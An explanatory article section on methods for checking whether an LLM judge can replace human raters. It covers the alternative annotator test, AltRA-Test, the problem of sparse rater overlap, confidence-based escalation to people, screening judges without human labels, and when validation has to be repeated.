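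Sampling by group, or stratified sampling, makes better use of the raters' time if the analysis corrects for the uneven sampling. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), two judges graded 3,000 answers and disagreed on 252. One of the researchers labelled all 252 and another 252 on which the judges agreed, without seeing either judge's verdict. The chosen judge, a DeepSeek model, matched the researcher on about 60% of the disputed answers and, going by the published figures, 94% of the undisputed ones. Counting the two groups equally would give 77% agreement overall. Weighting each group by its share of the 3,000 answers gives the correct figure of 91.4%.

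A single rater can't show how much people disagree, so each item needs several. The tests below need at least three. Many studies have fewer. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 13 of 49 studies used no human experts and that the median number of experts was three.

Raters may also need to be able to mark more than one answer as acceptable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) found in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that forcing raters to choose one answer can lead developers to pick a judge that performs up to 31% worse than the one they would pick if raters could mark several.

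Raters should grade each item before they see the judge's verdict. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues on the usual arrangement, in which a system shows its assessment and a person confirms or changes it. People usually went along with the system, even when it was wrong. If a developer then uses the reviewed verdicts as examples for the judge, those examples will include the judge's own mistakes.

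Independent grading can still be inconsistent. The same article cites work by Shankar and colleagues, who found that people refine their criteria as they grade, partly in response to the outputs they see. Raters can reduce this drift by grading a pilot batch, agreeing on the rubric, and then starting again with new items.

### The alternative annotator test

The alternative annotator test checks whether the judge could replace one of several people who have rated the same items. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed it for at least three raters and 50 to 100 items.

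The test sets one rater aside and uses the others as the standard. On each item, it compares how closely the judge and the absent rater match the others. For labels, closeness is the share of the others who chose the same label. For numerical scores, it depends on the distance from the others' scores. The test then calculates two rates:

ρ(judge) = share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the rater

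ρ(rater) = share of items on which the rater is at least as close as the judge

Ties count towards both ρ(judge) and ρ(rater). The judge beats the rater if ρ(judge) is significantly greater than ρ(rater) − ε, where ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. They repeat the comparison with each rater set aside in turn and correct for the number of comparisons. The judge passes if it beats at least half the raters.

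Suppose that on 100 items the judge is closer to the other raters 12 times, the absent rater is closer 18 times, and they tie 70 times. Counting ties for both, the rates are 0.82 and 0.88, so the judge is 6 points behind. With an allowance (ε) of 0.2, the shortfall is significantly smaller than the allowance (p = 0.006), so the judge counts as beating the rater despite doing slightly worse. With ε at 0.1, the difference isn't significant (p = 0.23), and the judge doesn't beat the rater. The allowance is largest for experts because their time costs most, but people often hire experts for tasks where mistakes are also more serious.

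Calderon and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B on ten datasets. Llama and Mistral could not process the two datasets with images. The table shows how many models passed when the prompt contained no examples.

| Task | Human raters | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | Crowd workers | 6 of 6 |
| Sentiment about aspects of a restaurant | Crowd workers | 5 of 6 |
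| Framing of climate articles | Skilled | 5 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions in images | Skilled | 2 of 4 |
| Quality of prompts | Skilled | 2 of 6 |
| Relation between two words | Crowd workers | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer youth | Experts | 2 of 6 |
| Describing abstract shapes | Crowd workers | 1 of 4 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | Experts | 0 of 6 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | Experts | 0 of 6 |

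In total, the models passed 25 of 56 attempts, but only 2 of 18 against experts, even with the larger allowance. Results also differed within a dataset. On skin lesions, all the models passed on questions about color but had trouble with those about shape.

Other prompting methods brought the number of datasets on which some model passed to nine. In repeated draws of three experts and 100 summaries, GPT-4o mini beat none of the experts when its prompt had no examples, but beat an average of 77% of them when it had four rated examples.

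A failed test doesn't prove that the judge is worse than people. When raters disagree a lot or each item has few ratings, the comparison is noisy and the judge will rarely pass. The MT-Bench items had about two raters each, so setting one aside usually left a single person as the standard.

Calderon and colleagues recommend choosing between judges by the average of ρ(judge) over all the raters. This usually gave the same ranking as accuracy or correlation, but on SummEval it put Mistral first, even though Mistral's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts' and GPT-4o's had 0.54. They attribute this partly to the uneven spread of the experts' scores. If most summaries earn high marks, a judge can stay close to the experts by giving high marks to everything.

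### Newer models and a newer test

The six models are now several generations old, so their results don't show whether a current judge would pass. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) ran a related test on 18 newer models and 20 datasets. This version works even when different people rate different items. It repeatedly draws a sample of items with three human ratings each, replaces one of the three with the judge's, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The judge passes if disagreement (1 − alpha) grows by less than 10% in at least 95% of the draws. For example, if the human ratings have an alpha of 0.60, disagreement starts at 0.40 and must stay below 0.44, so alpha must stay above 0.56.

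The judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairings (35%) when they reasoned before answering. Counting each judge's best result from up to five prompting methods raises the total to 95 (47%), but gives borderline judges several chances to pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed with at least one method on 16 of 20 datasets, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so on 8 of 17.

Whether a judge passed again depended heavily on the task. Every judge passed on restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where the three human raters had an alpha of 0.90. Replacing one of them with a judge lowered alpha to 0.61 at best. The overall pass rate can't be compared with the earlier one because the tests and most of the datasets are different and 11 of the newer models are small open ones.

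Omar and colleagues could check whether the test accepts the right judges on one image dataset, because its correct labels were known. The test accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompting method that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. In simulations with 100 items, the test accepted 88% of the judges that were more accurate than people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate.

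The test becomes meaningless when people barely agree with each other. In the simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. By that standard, no judge should replace the participants who rated film explanations, because their alpha was well below 0.2. A judge can also pass by agreeing with the larger of two groups of raters who hold different views. Like the two-step test in *Judge's Verdict*, both versions compare a judge with a particular set of people, so they don't detect biases that the judge and those people share.

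### Too few items with two ratings

To save money, a developer may have each person rate different items, with only a small overlap. The overlap shows how well people agree, so a small one makes the standard unreliable. SnipVote's *LLM Judge Validation Under Sparse Overlap* (2026), an AI-written summary of a September 2026 paper with the same title, reports that with a 5% overlap, decisions about whether to use a judge were wrong 25% of the time, and the choice of the best judge among ten was wrong 65% of the time.

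Suppose two people agree on 80% of pass/fail verdicts and half the outputs are good, so their true kappa is 0.60. If 1,000 items have human ratings but both people rated only 50 of them, the 95% margin of error on kappa is about ±0.22, and a judge with a kappa of 0.50 could look better or worse than a person by chance. If both people rated 250 items, the margin is about ±0.10.

The summary recommends an overlap of about 25%, though a judge close to the borderline would presumably need more. It adds that choosing the shared items from the most informative groups, instead of at random, can halve the number of good judges wrongly rejected. The 65% error rate in picking the best of ten judges is still better than chance, since a random choice would be wrong 90% of the time. Picking the second-best judge also does little harm if it is nearly as good as the best.

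Experts may be too scarce for even this much overlap. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (Fandina, Amram and colleagues, 2025) deals with old programming languages such as COBOL, where experts and human-rated outputs are both in short supply. It proposes SparseAlign, a method for assessing how well a judge agrees with people when there are few human labels.

### Letting the judge decide only some items

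A judge that fails these tests overall may still be reliable on the easier items. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) has a judge compare two outputs and estimate how likely people are to agree with its choice. If the estimate reaches a threshold, the method accepts the choice. Otherwise, the item goes to a stronger judge. If no judge is confident enough, the method gives no verdict and a person can decide.

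The method needs a good estimate of the judge's confidence, but judges tend to be overconfident. Jung and colleagues prompt the judge five times, each time with five examples of a different person's preferences, and average the resulting probabilities. For GPT-4 on one set of chatbot answers, this reduced the average gap between the judge's confidence and actual agreement from 0.217 to 0.095. Examples with randomly assigned preferences reduced it to 0.113, so most of the improvement came from varying the prompt rather than from modelling real people.

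The threshold comes from a calibration set of human preferences. The method starts with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and lowers it in steps. At each step, it counts how often the judge disagrees with the human majority on items above the threshold and calculates an upper limit for the true disagreement rate. It stops before that limit exceeds the rate the developer will accept.

For example, suppose a developer wants at least 90% agreement and accepts a 10% risk of missing that target. At one threshold, the judge decides 200 calibration items and disagrees with people on 12. The observed disagreement rate is 6% and the upper limit is 8.8%, which is below the 10% allowed, so this threshold is acceptable. At a lower threshold, the judge decides 300 items and disagrees on 25. The observed rate is 8.3%, but the upper limit is 10.8%, so the developer keeps the higher threshold.

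The guarantee is that, with a stated probability (90% in the example), the judge agrees with the human majority at least at the target rate on the items it decides. The guarantee is not certain because, by chance, the calibration set may be unrepresentative.

*Trust or Escalate* reports tests on summaries of online posts, with Mistral 7B as the first judge, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4. The figures are averages over 1,000 random splits of the data.

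| Target agreement | Agreement achieved | Items decided by a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72.2% | 96.0% |
| 80% | 81.3% | 77.9% |
| 90% | 90.9% | 55.7% |
| 95% | 95.6% | 28.9% |

With a target of 90%, agreement reached the target in 90.8% of the splits. When the researchers used the observed disagreement rate instead of the upper limit, with GPT-4 as the only judge, agreement reached the target in only 47.5% of the splits. High agreement requires people to decide many of the items themselves, over 44% at the 90% target.

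The guarantee depends on new items coming from the same source as the calibration set. If a new system makes more persuasive mistakes, the judge may be just as confident but wrong more often, and the procedure will not detect this. The guarantee also holds only on average across items, so the errors could all fall on one topic.

AI agents often attempt the same tasks, which makes their records similar, so 500 records of ten agents attempting 50 tasks contain much less information than records of 500 separate tasks. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that a method that ignores this similarity could appear to automate 98% of the grading, yet exceed its permitted error rate in 17.5% of repeated draws of the tasks. Drawing whole tasks instead of single records fixed the problem. With a permitted error rate of 10%, a small judge trained for the purpose could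 then decide 30% to 59% of the records.

Unanimity among several judges is a poor substitute for a calibrated threshold, since Kohli's nine judges were wrong on 9% of the sentence pairs on which they all agreed. Requiring unanimity can still help reduce false alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes monitoring at MagicSchool, a company whose AI products handle millions of messages from teachers and students each month. Its judges flagged suspect replies for human analysts, but only 0.6% of the flags were real problems. That share rose to 49% after the company began to fail a reply only when repeated runs of a judge all failed it, changed some judge models and made the rubrics less strict. The judges still caught every case in a set of very serious failures, but the company had made those cases up, so the test is weak evidence of whether the new rules miss milder failures.

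People should grade escalated items without seeing the judge's verdict. If they see it first, they may approve mistakes on the items where the judge is least reliable.

### Screening judges without human ratings

Some checks need no human ratings, so a developer can use them to drop poor judges before paying experts. In October 2026, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues tried this on an AI coach for dental hygiene students (*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, 2026). They trained two small models for the task, each on three different amounts of data. Five judges, three run on local computers and two commercial, then scored the models' feedback on seven measures.

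DeShong and colleagues first decided what to measure and used ordinary code to check whatever it could. They then looked for missing, impossible or constant scores, compared the local judges with the commercial ones, tested whether judges favoured their own model family, and checked whether the choice of coach depended on the judge. They also proposed, but did not carry out, a final stage in which experts would grade the feedback independently.

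Two local judges, Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 31B, passed the comparison with the commercial judges on six of the seven measures. No judge met the criterion for favouring models from its own family. The checks also showed that some of one coach's answers had been cut short, and that one commercial judge reported made-up content that no other judge found. Neither coach was clearly better. Granite-4.1-8B led in 29 of 35 combinations of judge and measure, but the other coach's cut-off answers explain part of that lead.

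The comparison with commercial judges is a weak test because a local judge passes if its agreement with them is not detectably different from their agreement with each other. Differences are harder to detect with fewer items, so more judges pass in a smaller study. In the alternative annotator test, by contrast, a judge passes only if there is enough evidence in its favour.

Screening can rule out a judge whose scores are unusable or one that clearly favours its own model family. It can't reveal a mistake that all the judges share, or show whether the judge that reported made-up content was wrong or was the only one to detect it. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote all the training scenarios and model feedback, and no dental expert checked them, so the coaches' training material could also contain mistakes.

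Running a judge twice is another easy check with the same weakness. *Reliability without Validity* found judges that scored very consistently on repeated runs but were severely biased towards answers in a particular position.

### When to repeat the tests

A new judge version needs a new test, even if the prompt stays the same. In experiments by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, switching the judge model changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, about twice the effect of a more detailed prompt, although accuracy barely changed. The test takes little work because the developer can run the new judge on outputs that people have already rated. But if the developer has used those ratings to tune the prompt, the test needs new ratings. The developer also has to choose a new confidence threshold, since the same confidence score may mean something different for the new model.

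A new system under test requires new human ratings, because the old ones cover other systems' outputs. Fiedler's comparison of two small models showed that error rates from one system can be badly misleading when applied to another. A new subject or type of question also requires new ratings. In *Reliability without Validity*, some of the 21 judges moved as many as 14 places in the rankings from one benchmark to another.

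Changing the rubric can make the old human ratings out of date. If the new wording only clarifies what the raters already had in mind, their ratings still apply, and the developer can rerun the judge on the same items. If it changes what counts as a good output, people have to rate the items again under the new rubric before the developer can check the judge against them.
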